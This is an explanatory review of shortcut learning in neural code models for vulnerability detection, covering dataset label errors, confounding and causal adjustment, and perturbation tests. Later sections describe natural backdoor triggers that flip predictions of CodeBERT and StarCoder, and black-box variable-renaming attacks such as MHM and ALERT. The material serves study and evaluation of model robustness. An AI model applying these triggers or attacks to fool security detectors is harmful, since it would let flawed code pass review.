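# Shortcut Learning in Neural Models of Source Code, and Whether Causal Training Removes It

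## What is a shortcut in a code model, and what would it mean to remove one?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and classifies it, describes it or continues it. Programmers use code models to find security flaws, suggest names and write new code. Like other neural networks, these models often learn to rely on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but don't make it right. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In source code, they usually suspect identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types), the library functions that a program calls, its formatting, and the habits of particular projects.

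In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) took CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code and comments, and trained it further to recognise vulnerable functions. They tested it on `av_fft_init`, a short function from FFmpeg, an open-source audio and video library. The function reserves memory for a data structure, calls another function to initialise it, frees the memory if the initialisation fails, and returns the result. CodeBERT put the probability of a vulnerability at 0.95, in agreement with the dataset's label. When the researchers renamed the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 0.23. Renaming the variables doesn't change what the function does, so any vulnerability in the original is still there.

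It is not clear what is wrong with the function. Rahman and colleagues describe the flaw as a memory leak (memory that a program never releases) and blame the call that frees the structure. But the function does free the structure on failure, and on success it returns the structure to the caller. George (2013), in *lavc/avfft*, a one-line change to FFmpeg, repaired the same function by filling the new memory with zeros, to "Prevent an invalid free in case of init failure". If the dataset's label comes from that repair, the flaw is uninitialised memory, and a reader can recognise it only by knowing what the initialising function does when it fails. The fall from 0.95 to 0.23 is the same under either explanation, but the uncertainty makes it harder to say what CodeBERT should have relied on instead.

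In this literature, a causal feature is a part of the program that makes the label true, such as memory that the program frees without having initialised it. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the data for some other reason, and this link is called a spurious correlation. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions. A semantics-preserving transformation, such as renaming a variable, changes a program's text but not its behaviour. It is an adversarial rewrite if someone chooses it to make a model err. The renaming of `av_fft_init` was adversarial because Rahman and colleagues drew the new names from those their model associated with harmless functions; random names reduced the model's performance only slightly.

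Whether a name is spurious depends on the task. A variable name cannot make a function vulnerable, because vulnerability depends on what the code does. But variable names can be relevant when the task is to suggest a name for a function, since the right answer is itself a programmer's choice. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe a model that correctly proposed "sort" for a function, but proposed "open" after they renamed its variable `arr` to `f`. They suspect that `f` often stands for a file in the training functions called "open". Yet when they replaced every identifier with a placeholder, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) fell by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python. Removing every name to prevent such errors therefore also removes useful information.

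### From program text to prediction

CodeBERT receives a program as a sequence of tokens: keywords, operators, punctuation, and names or pieces of names. The network assigns each token a vector of numbers and recombines the vectors over many layers, so that each comes to reflect the tokens around it. A small classifier turns the result into a probability. A compiler treats the names `s` and `out1` as interchangeable, but the network represents them as different tokens with different vectors, which reflect the contexts where each appeared in the training data.

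Other models receive more of the program's structure. An abstract syntax tree breaks a function down into blocks, statements and expressions, with names and constants as its leaves. A control-flow graph has an arrow from each statement to those that may run next; in `av_fft_init` it branches at the test for failed initialisation. A data-flow graph links the places where a program writes and reads the same variable. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) combined all three with the order of the tokens into one graph per function, and trained a graph neural network on these graphs. In such a network, each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours.

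Renaming a variable leaves the shape of all these graphs unchanged, but names still matter because they stay on the nodes. In Zhou and colleagues' graph, every node carries a vector computed from its piece of source text. *On using distributed representations of source code* (Coimbra, Reis and colleagues, 2021) applies code2vec to vulnerability detection. Code2vec represents a function as a collection of paths through the syntax tree, and each path keeps the text at its two ends. For the statement `x = 7`, the path runs from the name up to the assignment and down to the number, with "x" and "7" attached, so a network can learn from that text and neglect the path between.

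Vulnerability detection labels each function as vulnerable or not. Code classification sorts programs into categories, function naming supplies a name for a given function body, and generation continues a program or writes one from a description. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines ten understanding and generation tasks, over 14 datasets, into one benchmark. For training, these tasks are more alike than they seem. Gao and colleagues point out that generating text amounts to repeated classification, because at each step the network scores every entry in its vocabulary and picks one.

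### Why low average error favours shortcuts

Training adjusts the network's parameters so as to minimise the average error on the training set,

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a program, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's output and L the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a vulnerable function a prediction of 0.95 costs 0.05, and a prediction of 0.23 costs 1.47. The formula contains programs, labels and outputs, and no term for the reason behind an output. Any feature that moves probability towards the right labels will lower the sum. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that training favours the spurious feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real one. That is a fair description of a variable name next to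 a chain of memory operations.

The usual test, on examples split off at random from the training data, does not reveal a shortcut, because those examples have the same regularities as the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. Detecting such a shortcut requires a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later given. For code models, the shift of most practical interest is to a project the model was not trained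 on.

### Devign and Big-Vul

Two collections of C and C++ functions supply much of the evidence on vulnerability detection. Devign, which shares its name with Zhou and colleagues' model, originally covered four projects. They released data from two, which *Old but Gold* (2021) identifies as FFmpeg and QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware. The public version holds 27,318 functions. Coimbra and colleagues' counts for the standard training, validation and test sets show that 12,460 of them, or 45.6%, are vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues report 53.22%, which does not fit these counts. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) still uses Devign as the benchmark for defect detection.

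Big-Vul draws on the CVE database, the public register of known vulnerabilities. In *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) collected 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types from 348 GitHub projects. *Coca* (2024) reports 264,919 functions in the dataset, 4.46% of them vulnerable, while Rahman and colleagues used a version with 188,636 functions, 5.78% of them vulnerable. A program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be about 94% accurate on Rahman's version, which is why researchers report F1 for Big-Vul. On Devign's test set, the same program would be 54.1% accurate. The entries on the 2021 leaderboard that Coimbra and colleagues reproduce score between 59.37% and 66.62%, at most about 12.5 points higher, so shortcuts could account for only a small amount of successful detection there.

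In both datasets the labels come from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. For Devign, Zhou and colleagues filtered commits by security keywords in their messages, and four security researchers spent 600 hours deciding which ones repaired a vulnerability. They labeled the earlier version of every function changed in those commits as vulnerable. Big-Vul uses the same rule for changed functions and labels the repaired versions and the unchanged functions as harmless. The rule is easy to apply but often wrong, since a security fix may also tidy up nearby code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 50 of the Devign functions labeled vulnerable by hand and could confirm only 24% of them. For Big-Vul, they cite an earlier check that confirmed 25%.

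Such label errors complicate any talk of causal features. If three quarters of the "vulnerable" functions are not vulnerable, a perfect vulnerability detector would disagree with a large share of the labels. To lower its training error, a model has to predict which functions a security commit is likely to touch, and names and project habits may be good evidence of that.

### Confounders and the backdoor formula

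Projects' naming habits can make a harmless variable name look like a sign of vulnerability. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 functions from project A, where 60% are vulnerable, and 1,000 from project B, where 10% are. The variable name `ctx` occurs in 90% of A's functions and 10% of B's. Within each project, functions that use `ctx` are exactly as likely to be vulnerable as functions that don't.

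| Project | `ctx` present | Functions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 900 | 540 |
| A | no | 100 | 60 |
| B | yes | 100 | 10 |
| B | no | 900 | 90 |

Of the 1,000 functions that contain `ctx`, 550 (55%) are vulnerable, compared with 150 (15%) of the 1,000 that lack it. The name is unrelated to risk within each project, but across both, functions that contain it are nearly four times as likely to be vulnerable.

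Training would teach a model to use that. A model that predicts the overall rate of 35% for every function has an average cross-entropy of 0.65. Predicting 55% for functions with `ctx` and 15% for the rest lowers it to 0.56.

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, shows where the correlation comes from. One arrow runs from project to name, because projects have naming habits, and another runs from project to vulnerability, but none runs from name to vulnerability. The project is a confounder, meaning a variable that influences both of the others. The path from name through project to vulnerability is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the name.

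Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses what would happen if someone set the name by hand. P(Y|X = x) is the risk among functions that happen to have the name. P(Y|do(X = x)) is the risk if an outsider put the name into functions regardless of project, which deletes the arrow from project to name. A randomised trial does the same when it assigns a treatment by lot. Without a trial, one can sometimes calculate the answer from ordinary data by the backdoor formula

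P(Y|do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(Y|X = x, m) P(m),

where m runs over the values of the confounder. The ordinary conditional probability has the same form, except that it weights each project by P(m|x), its share among functions with the name. With those weights A counts for 90% when `ctx` is present, and the risk comes out at 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. The backdoor formula uses each project's share of the whole dataset, which gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. Without `ctx` the calculation is the same, so the adjusted risk is 35% either way, and the apparent effect of the name is gone.

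On the original data, the adjusted model predicts 35% for every function, and its loss goes back up to 0.65, higher than that of the model with the shortcut. It does better only after a shift. Suppose that in a new project C, programmers write `ctx` as often as in A but only 10% of functions are vulnerable. The model with the shortcut then has an average loss of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the adjusted model. Differences this large between projects are plausible. Among the functions that Zhou and colleagues could turn into graphs, 68% were vulnerable in the Linux kernel and 32% in Wireshark.

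*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states two conditions for the formula. None of the variables in the adjustment may be an effect of X, and together they must block every backdoor path between X and Y. The second condition is harder to satisfy. Rahman and colleagues imagine junior developers who favour the name `myvar` and also make more mistakes. If nobody recorded the developers' experience, averaging over projects would leave that correlation in place. The data must also contain the necessary combinations of names and projects. If nobody in project B had ever written `ctx`, we could not estimate the risk of `ctx` in B from the data, and names that appear in only one project are common in real code. Rahman and colleagues' method, CausalVul, takes the entire program as X and averages over names and library calls, so the same conditions apply to it in a more complicated setting.

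### Direct and indirect effects

The graph above describes how functions come to be vulnerable. A second graph describes how a model computes its output. This graph may well have an arrow from names to output, since the model computes its output only from the text, which includes the names. Renaming the variables of `av_fft_init` intervened on this second graph and changed the predicted probability by 0.23 − 0.95 = −0.72.

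Such an effect can travel by several routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the harm by one route partly cancels against the benefit by the other. The total effect of changing X from a reference value x\* to x is E(Yₓ) − E(Yₓ\*), the difference in the expected outcome. For the natural direct effect one changes X to x but holds the intermediate variable Z at the value it would have had under x\*:

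NDE = E(Y with X = x and Z = Zₓ\*) − E(Yₓ\*).

Gao and colleagues apply this to identifiers. In their graph, names influence the prediction both directly and through what they call combined knowledge, the model's joint reading of names and surrounding code. Suppose a model gives the answer "sort" a score of 0.4 with placeholders for names, 0.9 with the real names, and 0.6 when the real names act only by the direct route. The total effect is then 0.5 and the direct effect 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the indirect effect. Gao and colleagues subtract the direct effect, which they regard as misleading, and keep the indirect effect, which they regard as useful. Pearl's definitions specify how to calculate these effects but not which of them are misleading, and `f` could mislead a model through the joint reading as well.

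### Three meanings of "removed"

The claim that a method removes a shortcut may mean that the model no longer represents the feature, no longer uses it, or no longer errs when the feature changes. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

The strictest standard is that the feature be absent from the model's internal representation. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the feature from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe does not establish that the feature affects the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, found that how well a probe could recover a property did not predict whether the model used it in its main task. It instead erased the property from the vectors and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Erasure can do other damage, however. *Improving Causal Interventions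 in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three erasure methods and found that with the older one, INLP, deleting random information did more harm than deleting the target property in two cases out of three. The two newer methods did not have this problem. For many code tasks, complete erasure would be the wrong goal, because a model that retained no information about the names in a program could hardly continue it.

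A model no longer uses a feature if changing only that feature doesn't change the output. If renaming a single function changes the output, the model still uses names. It is much harder to prove that the model doesn't use them, because its output may stay the same for a thousand random names and still change for the few that were frequent in one class of its training data.

Errors are the easiest effect to count, but they are also the easiest to misinterpret. If the probability for `av_fft_init` had dropped from 0.95 to 0.60, a threshold of 0.5 would still have given the correct answer, even though the names clearly affected the prediction. The flat prediction of 35% in the invented example does not use `ctx`, so renaming cannot change it, but at the same threshold it misses every vulnerable function. Robustness to renaming therefore means little without the accuracy on the original programs.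 It also does not rule out other shortcuts. A model that has stopped relying on variable names may rely more on library calls instead, and it will then pass every renaming test but fail on the first project that uses a different library.

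## Which surface features predict the label, and how do they get into the data?

The earlier checks of Devign and Big-Vul showed that security commits are an unreliable source of labels. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined how the labels go wrong. Two security researchers drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul, a newer and larger collection, and read the commits that had changed them. They confirmed the label for 47 functions in Devign, 39 in Big-Vul and 65 in DiverseVul. The Devign and Big-Vul figures are higher than in the earlier checks but still below half. The reasons for the errors show how particular surface features become tied to the label.

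### Library calls and formatting

Suppose a programmer repairs a buffer overflow by giving a function an extra parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls it must then change too, so the labelling rule marks all the callers as vulnerable. Risse and colleagues attribute between 38% and 66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, to such knock-on changes. The name of the called function then predicts the label, although the flaw was never in the callers. Adding the repaired callers as harmless examples would not remove this correlation, because half of the functions with that call would still be labelled vulnerable, compared with about 5% of Big-Vul as a whole.

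Formatting can become predictive of the label in a similar way. Some security commits also remove white space or add comments in functions unrelated to the flaw, and the rule marks those functions as vulnerable too. Unrelated edits account for 8% of the wrong labels in Devign and 31% in each of the other two datasets. When these edits only change style, a model can lower its training error by learning to recognize untidy code.

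Formatting also reveals the project. If one project puts every single-line block in braces and another doesn't, and more of the first project's functions are vulnerable, braces predict the label as `ctx` did in the invented example. How much of the formatting reaches the network depends on how researchers prepare the code. Discarding white space removes indentation but leaves optional braces and comments. Risse and Böhme, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found that detectors overfit to features unrelated to the vulnerability.

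The choice of harmless functions also affects the result. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that detectors with reported recall or F1 scores of up to 99% did worse on entire codebases than on the functions in the fixing commits. A commit covers a small part of a project, so cues that separate vulnerable and harmless functions within it may be useless in the rest of the code.

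### Project-specific names and the Cond-Idf measure

Programmers invent names, so names vary more between projects than library calls do. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, measured how this affects CodeBERT. They collected 1,000 GitHub projects by searching commit messages for keywords, balanced the vulnerable and harmless samples, and trained the model to tell them apart on 80% of the samples from 700 projects. Its accuracy was 81.66% on the remaining samples from those projects and 64.01% on samples from 200 unseen ones. In type inference for TypeScript, where the model predicts the data type of a variable, parameter or function, accuracy fell from 62.88% to 51.20% on unseen projects.

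Li and colleagues blame words that accompany a label but occur in few projects. They measure this with conditional inverse document frequency, or Cond-Idf. For a word w, a label l and a collection Π of N projects,

Cond-Idf(w, l, Π) = p(l | w) · log(N / |{π ∈ Π : w ∈ π}|).

The first factor is the share of the word's occurrences that come with the label. The second is larger for words that fewer projects contain, and it is zero for a word that every project uses. For example, using natural logarithms, a name that occurs in 7 of 700 projects, with 90% of its uses in vulnerable functions, would score 0.9 × ln(700/7) = 4.14. If `malloc`, the standard C function for reserving memory, occurred in 350 of the projects, with 60% of its uses in vulnerable functions, it would score only 0.6 × ln(700/350) = 0.42.

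The measure identifies project-specific words better than it identifies useful shortcuts. In the earlier example with projects A and B, `ctx` predicted the label well, but its Cond-Idf is zero because both projects used it. The formula also ignores how common the label is overall. In a balanced dataset, a name that occurs equally often in both classes does not help a model predict the label, but it scores 0.5 × ln 700 = 3.28 if it appears in only one of 700 projects. A word that appears in 70 projects, and only in vulnerable functions, scores 2.30.

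Li and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which words CodeBERT relied on. This method moves in small steps from an input of zeros to the real program. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each token, and it uses these measurements to calculate the token's contribution, or attribution. They averaged each word's attributions across the test programs and looked at the top 1% of words.

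| Share of programmer-chosen names | Vulnerability detection | Type inference |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole vocabulary | 51.8% | 12.3% |
| In the top 1% by attribution | 86.9% | 50.0% |

In 48.1% of the vulnerability samples, the three tokens with the highest attributions were all names of this kind. In one sample that allocated memory with `malloc` and never freed it, the model put almost all the weight on function and variable names instead of the call. Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022), in *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, similarly found that spurious correlations "consistently steer" the decisions of a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign.

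The evidence from type inference is weaker. The names in the table's last column are the tokens whose types the model has to predict, so one would expect the model to use them. Such a name was among the top three tokens in 74.8% of the samples but was the top token in only 12.8%.

To compare the attributions with Cond-Idf, Li and colleagues then ranked the words by attribution and fitted a tenth-degree polynomial to their Cond-Idf values in that order. They report that the curve "positively correlates" with the attributions in both tasks, but they give no correlation coefficient, and a smooth curve doesn't show how widely individual words scatter around it. The comparison supports the claim that heavily weighted words tend to be project-specific. It doesn't establish how much of the drop from 82% to 64% those words cause, since unseen projects also contain different kinds of code and flaws.

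### Function size and other code metrics

A function's length also predicts its label, and replacing every name with a placeholder would leave the structure and most of the length intact. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this in PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding and colleagues built from Big-Vul, DiverseVul and other collections, with fewer duplicates and stricter labels. The paper sorts the training functions by number of tokens into five groups of roughly equal size. In the shortest group (up to 79 tokens), 0.27% of functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest (661 or more), a ratio of about 34. The ratio was 6.1 in Big-Vul and 13.4 in MegaVul, another large collection, so stricter labelling evidently does not remove the link.

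Part of this correlation is probably real, because a long function has more places for a mistake, but it also has more lines for a security commit to touch. Whatever the correlation's cause, a model can use it to predict the label. Bian and colleagues ranked PrimeVul's functions by length alone and scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random vulnerable function ranks above a random harmless one. The score was comparable to that of CodeBERT trained on the dataset.

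Most repairs add code, such as a missing check. In 81.1% of the training pairs, the repaired function was longer than the vulnerable one, so a model that treated longer functions as more likely to be vulnerable would rank these pairs the wrong way round. Four similar networks, CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each gave the vulnerable version the higher probability of being vulnerable in fewer than half of 564 test pairs. When the repair had lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT ranked only 25.8% of the pairs correctly.

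A repair changes content as well as length, so Bian and colleagues separated the two. They took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer by the same margin. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher probability in 12% of these pairs before the comments were added and in 91% afterwards. For the other three networks, the share was 19–28% before and 59–89% afterwards. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so it was the extra text that changed the networks' predictions.

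Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested how well simple code metrics predict whether a function is labelled vulnerable. They described each PrimeVul function by 23 numbers, including counts of local variables, loops, type casts and pointer operations, and the depth of its syntax tree. An ensemble of conventional classifiers trained on these numbers reached an F1 score of 20.32%, compared with 20.69% for UniXcoder, the best language model they tested, and 4.42% for random guessing. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the ensemble's score. Leaving out any one metric made little difference, as one would expect if many of them partly measure size.

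Two detectors can score equally well by finding different flaws, so similar scores do not prove that the language models use the same information as the metrics. To test this, Weissberg and colleagues added the 23 metrics to the models' internal vectors and retrained the final classifiers. The F1 scores changed by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which suggests that the metrics added no new information. They also compared earlier and later versions of each function to test how well the change in its metrics predicted the change in a model's output. The metrics explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, all models of about 125 million parameters.

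They interpret this as causal dependence, but the test cannot separate the metrics from other changes in the code. A real commit may add a variable, a name and a safety check at once, and the model could be responding to any of them. Bian and colleagues' test with comments is better evidence of a shortcut because it left the program unchanged, although it covers only length. For two models of about seven billion parameters, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the metrics explained almost none of the variance. Since these models also had lower F1 scores than UniXcoder, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they use other simple features, but this is still a guess. GPT-4o scored 5.31%, but it was only prompted, not trained on PrimeVul, so it could not have learned the dataset's regularities that way.

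### Why missing context favours shortcuts

The usual form of the task may leave a model with little to learn except surface features. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% define the task as judging a single function. Their two reviewers then examined the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to judge it.

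One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running neural networks on small devices. It divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if the value is zero. Whether that can happen depends on the function's callers, which may rule out zero beforehand. In other cases, as with `av_fft_init`, the missing information was the behaviour of a function that the code calls. The reviewers also took 90 functions labelled harmless in the datasets and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable, which they managed for 82.

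A function with an unchecked division is harmless if its callers always check the divisor and vulnerable if they don't. Two functions with identical logic can therefore have different labels because they come from projects with different calling code. When that code is not in the model's input, only names, formatting and the choice of library calls indicate which project a function comes from, and therefore which label it is likely to have. Training reinforces the use of these cues in place of the missing context.

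Risse and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the label without any program logic. They reduced every function to a count of each word in it, then trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on these counts.

| Dataset | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

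The Big-Vul result is striking because so few functions in that dataset are vulnerable. The F1 score on Devign is less impressive, since labeling every function in the standard test set vulnerable would score about 0.63. Accuracy is a better guide for Devign. The word-count classifier reached 63.2% and the best published detector 67.6%, compared with about 54% for always answering "not vulnerable", so word counts account for roughly two thirds of the detector's advantage over that baseline. On DiverseVul, the classifier falls far short of the best model, which must be using information that the classifier could not extract from word counts.

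Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that leading detectors rely on spurious features, yet they also call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good performance. That claim goes too far, because a function's text can contain real evidence of a vulnerability. A function that divides by an unchecked parameter is more suspect than one that checks it, even if confirming the bug requires looking at its callers. Word counts can also capture real evidence, such as a call to a dangerous library function. Their experiments do show that a high score on Devign or Big-Vul is poor evidence that a model understands vulnerabilities.

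### Natural backdoors

In security research, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. (The term is unrelated to the backdoor paths of causal graphs.) *Securing Code Understanding* looks for natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on models nobody has tampered with. Its method searches for a sequence of tokens that, when added to a variable or function name, pushes the model towards a chosen answer on as many programs as possible.

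On Devign, the best triggers changed "vulnerable" predictions to "harmless" in 57% of cases for CodeBERT, 74% for UniXcoder and 10% for CodeT5. They changed "harmless" to "vulnerable" in 18%, 62% and 3% of cases. Triggers had less effect on generated text. For the same three models, they succeeded in 1% to 22% of cases in code summarisation, where a trigger might have to turn "open" into "close", and in 1% to 9% in code repair. Two models of about a billion parameters, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, were no more resistant in summarisation, with rates of 3% to 10%. In one case, replacing the string `id` with `jupyter_eid` led StarCoder to describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

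To trace the triggers back to the training data, the researchers calculated a z-score for each token t,

z = (xₜ − μ) / σ,

where xₜ is the share of the token's occurrences that come with the target label, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these shares over the whole vocabulary. They counted a token as biased if its z-score exceeded 3. They report this analysis for code search (finding code that matches a query in plain language) and code summarisation, so it does not explain the high rates in vulnerability detection. In those two tasks, each trigger they examined contained at least one biased token. For queries with the word "file", the trigger was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, in which `filename` had a z-score of 6.50.

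With the full trigger inserted, programs ranked on average 31% of the way down CodeBERT's search results. Removing `filename` from the trigger lowered them to 41%, whereas removing unbiased tokens generally had little effect. But the five most biased tokens by z-score were only slightly more effective than five random tokens. The high success rates come from optimised combinations such as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, a name few programmers would write. These rates measure what an attacker could achieve and overstate how often ordinary names mislead these models.

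### When a name is real evidence

A token with a high z-score is not necessarily spurious. A function with a variable called `filename` very probably does handle a file, and a code search engine would be worse if it ignored that. The programmer's purpose influences both the name and what the function does, so the name is evidence of the correct answer even though it doesn't cause it. This evidence may remain reliable in new projects, because programmers everywhere choose names to inform their readers, but it fails when someone picks a name to deceive.

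In one of Li and colleagues' examples, CodeBERT had to infer the type of a variable called `isFatal`, whose value was `false`. It focused on words such as `Error` and on the variable's name, ignored `false`, and wrongly predicted an error type. Li and colleagues count the name among the shortcuts. But many programmers begin the names of Boolean variables with "is", so a model that had learned this convention could have predicted the right type from the name alone.

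Researchers disagree more openly about library calls. Rahman and colleagues treat them as possible spurious features. Das, Shafiq and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, classify identifiers and formatting as spurious but calls to notoriously dangerous functions as genuine vulnerability features. *Securing Code Understanding* takes a similar view of `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. It says the problem is a model's excessive reliance on such a call, and acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear. It makes sense to treat calls differently from variable names because replacing a library call with a call to another function can change what the program does.

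Still, a dangerous call rarely determines the label by itself. Das and colleagues reproduce two test programs that copy ten integers with `memcpy`. The vulnerable program reserves only 10 bytes for them, while the repaired one reserves `10*sizeof(int)`, which is enough. Both use the same variable names and calls, so a model that relied on `memcpy` would make the same prediction for each. When Das and colleagues edited vulnerable programs to remove the flaw, the five detectors they tested still predicted a vulnerability in about 84% of cases on average.

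## How can one tell that a model is using a shortcut?

Even if a feature predicts the label in a dataset, a model trained on that dataset may not use it as a shortcut. To find out, researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes, estimate how much such changes affect accuracy on average, or trace individual predictions back to parts of the input. These methods sometimes disagree, and each can miss a shortcut that accounts for most of a model's score.

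### Misleading names and calls that never run

Rahman and colleagues looked for shortcuts in CodeBERT and two related models: GraphCodeBERT, which is also pretrained on data flow, and UniXcoder, which is also pretrained on syntax trees. They trained each model on Devign and on Big-Vul, then altered only the test programs.

In the experiment they call PerturbVar, they ranked variable names by how often each occurs, separately for vulnerable and harmless training functions. They then renamed variables in each test function using the most frequent names from the opposite class, leaving out any name that also occurred in the function's own class. PerturbAPI adds library calls typical of the opposite class, in blocks of five calls at five random positions. Each block is behind a condition that is never true, so the calls never run. PerturbJoint combines both changes. The table gives F1 scores,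 with new names drawn from the five most frequent.

| Change to the test programs | CodeBERT, Devign | UniXcoder, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Opposite-class names | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Opposite-class calls | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
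| Names and calls together | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Since none of these changes affects what a program does, the networks must have been using names and calls. The scores are a poor guide to how much they did so, particularly on Devign, where labeling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of about 0.63. A network that began to raise false alarms everywhere would hardly lose any F1. GraphCodeBERT may have done something like this. Opposite-class calls cut its score on Devign from 0.62 to 0.47, but when the researchers also replaced the names with some of the 50 most frequent from the opposite class, the score rose to 0.60. The second misleading change is unlikely to have made the network better at finding vulnerabilities.

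PerturbAPI also makes every function longer, which can itself change a model's prediction. Bian and colleagues found that padding alone raises the predicted probability of a vulnerability. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so inserted code can also push the flaw past that limit. According to *StagedVulBERT* (2024), only 61% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions fit within 512 tokens even before code is inserted, compared with 83% of all its functions.

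The random dead code is a control for both effects, and it barely changed the scores. This rules out both effects as explanations if the random blocks were as long as the blocks of calls, which Rahman and colleagues don't specify. The type of error is also evidence against length as the explanation. With Devign's mix of labels, an F1 of 0.34 means that UniXcoder missed more than half of the vulnerable functions. The length shortcut that Bian and colleagues measured on PrimeVul would have made it report more of them.

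PerturbVar keeps the length roughly constant but uses extreme names. Vulnerable functions are rare in Big-Vul, so a name that is frequent among them and never occurs in a harmless function probably belongs to a single project. Such names help expose a shortcut, but few programmers outside that project would use them.

Besides surface changes, a test also needs edits that ought to change the model's answer. Das and colleagues made such edits to the parts of programs that cause a vulnerability. When the edits concerned overflows, all five of their detectors lost precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real), and SySeVR lost the most, 48% on average. For flaws in numeric range checks, LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, lost the most, 33%.

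### Why random names miss the shortcut

Random renaming removes the evidence in the original names without adding evidence for the opposite class. Suppose a model classifies `av_fft_init` by adding up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the function is vulnerable. The original names contribute +2 and the rest of the code contributes +1, for a total of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Random names that the model associates with neither class contribute 0, which lowers the total to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The model still predicts "vulnerable", so the F1 score doesn't change. Names from harmless functions that contribute −2.2 lower the total to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23, which changes the prediction to "not vulnerable". The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.23 match what CodeBERT produced for this function, but the split between names and other code is invented.

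Random renaming measures how much of a model's score depends on the original names, which for Rahman and colleagues' networks was between 0 and 0.04. Renaming with opposite-class names measures how far names can override everything else. A small drop in score from random names and a large drop from opposite-class names means that the networks had learned associations with names but seldom needed them to get the ordinary test programs right.

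### Searching for a name that works

An attacker can search for the variable renaming that does the most damage to a particular prediction, instead of drawing names from a list. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides these attacks into three steps: collecting candidate names, deciding which variables to change first, and searching for the best combination. The attacker needs only the model's outputs, so the attack also works on models that run on someone else's server.

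The earlier attacks differ mainly in how they carry out these steps. MHM tries random replacements and uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method, to decide which to keep. ALERT hides a variable and uses a version of CodeBERT to suggest names that fit the gap. It starts with the variables whose removal most changes the attacked model's confidence. It first searches greedily, changing one variable at a time and keeping the most damaging name, then switches to a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the most successful renamings. RNNS ranks variables by the effect of replacing them with real names instead of hiding them.

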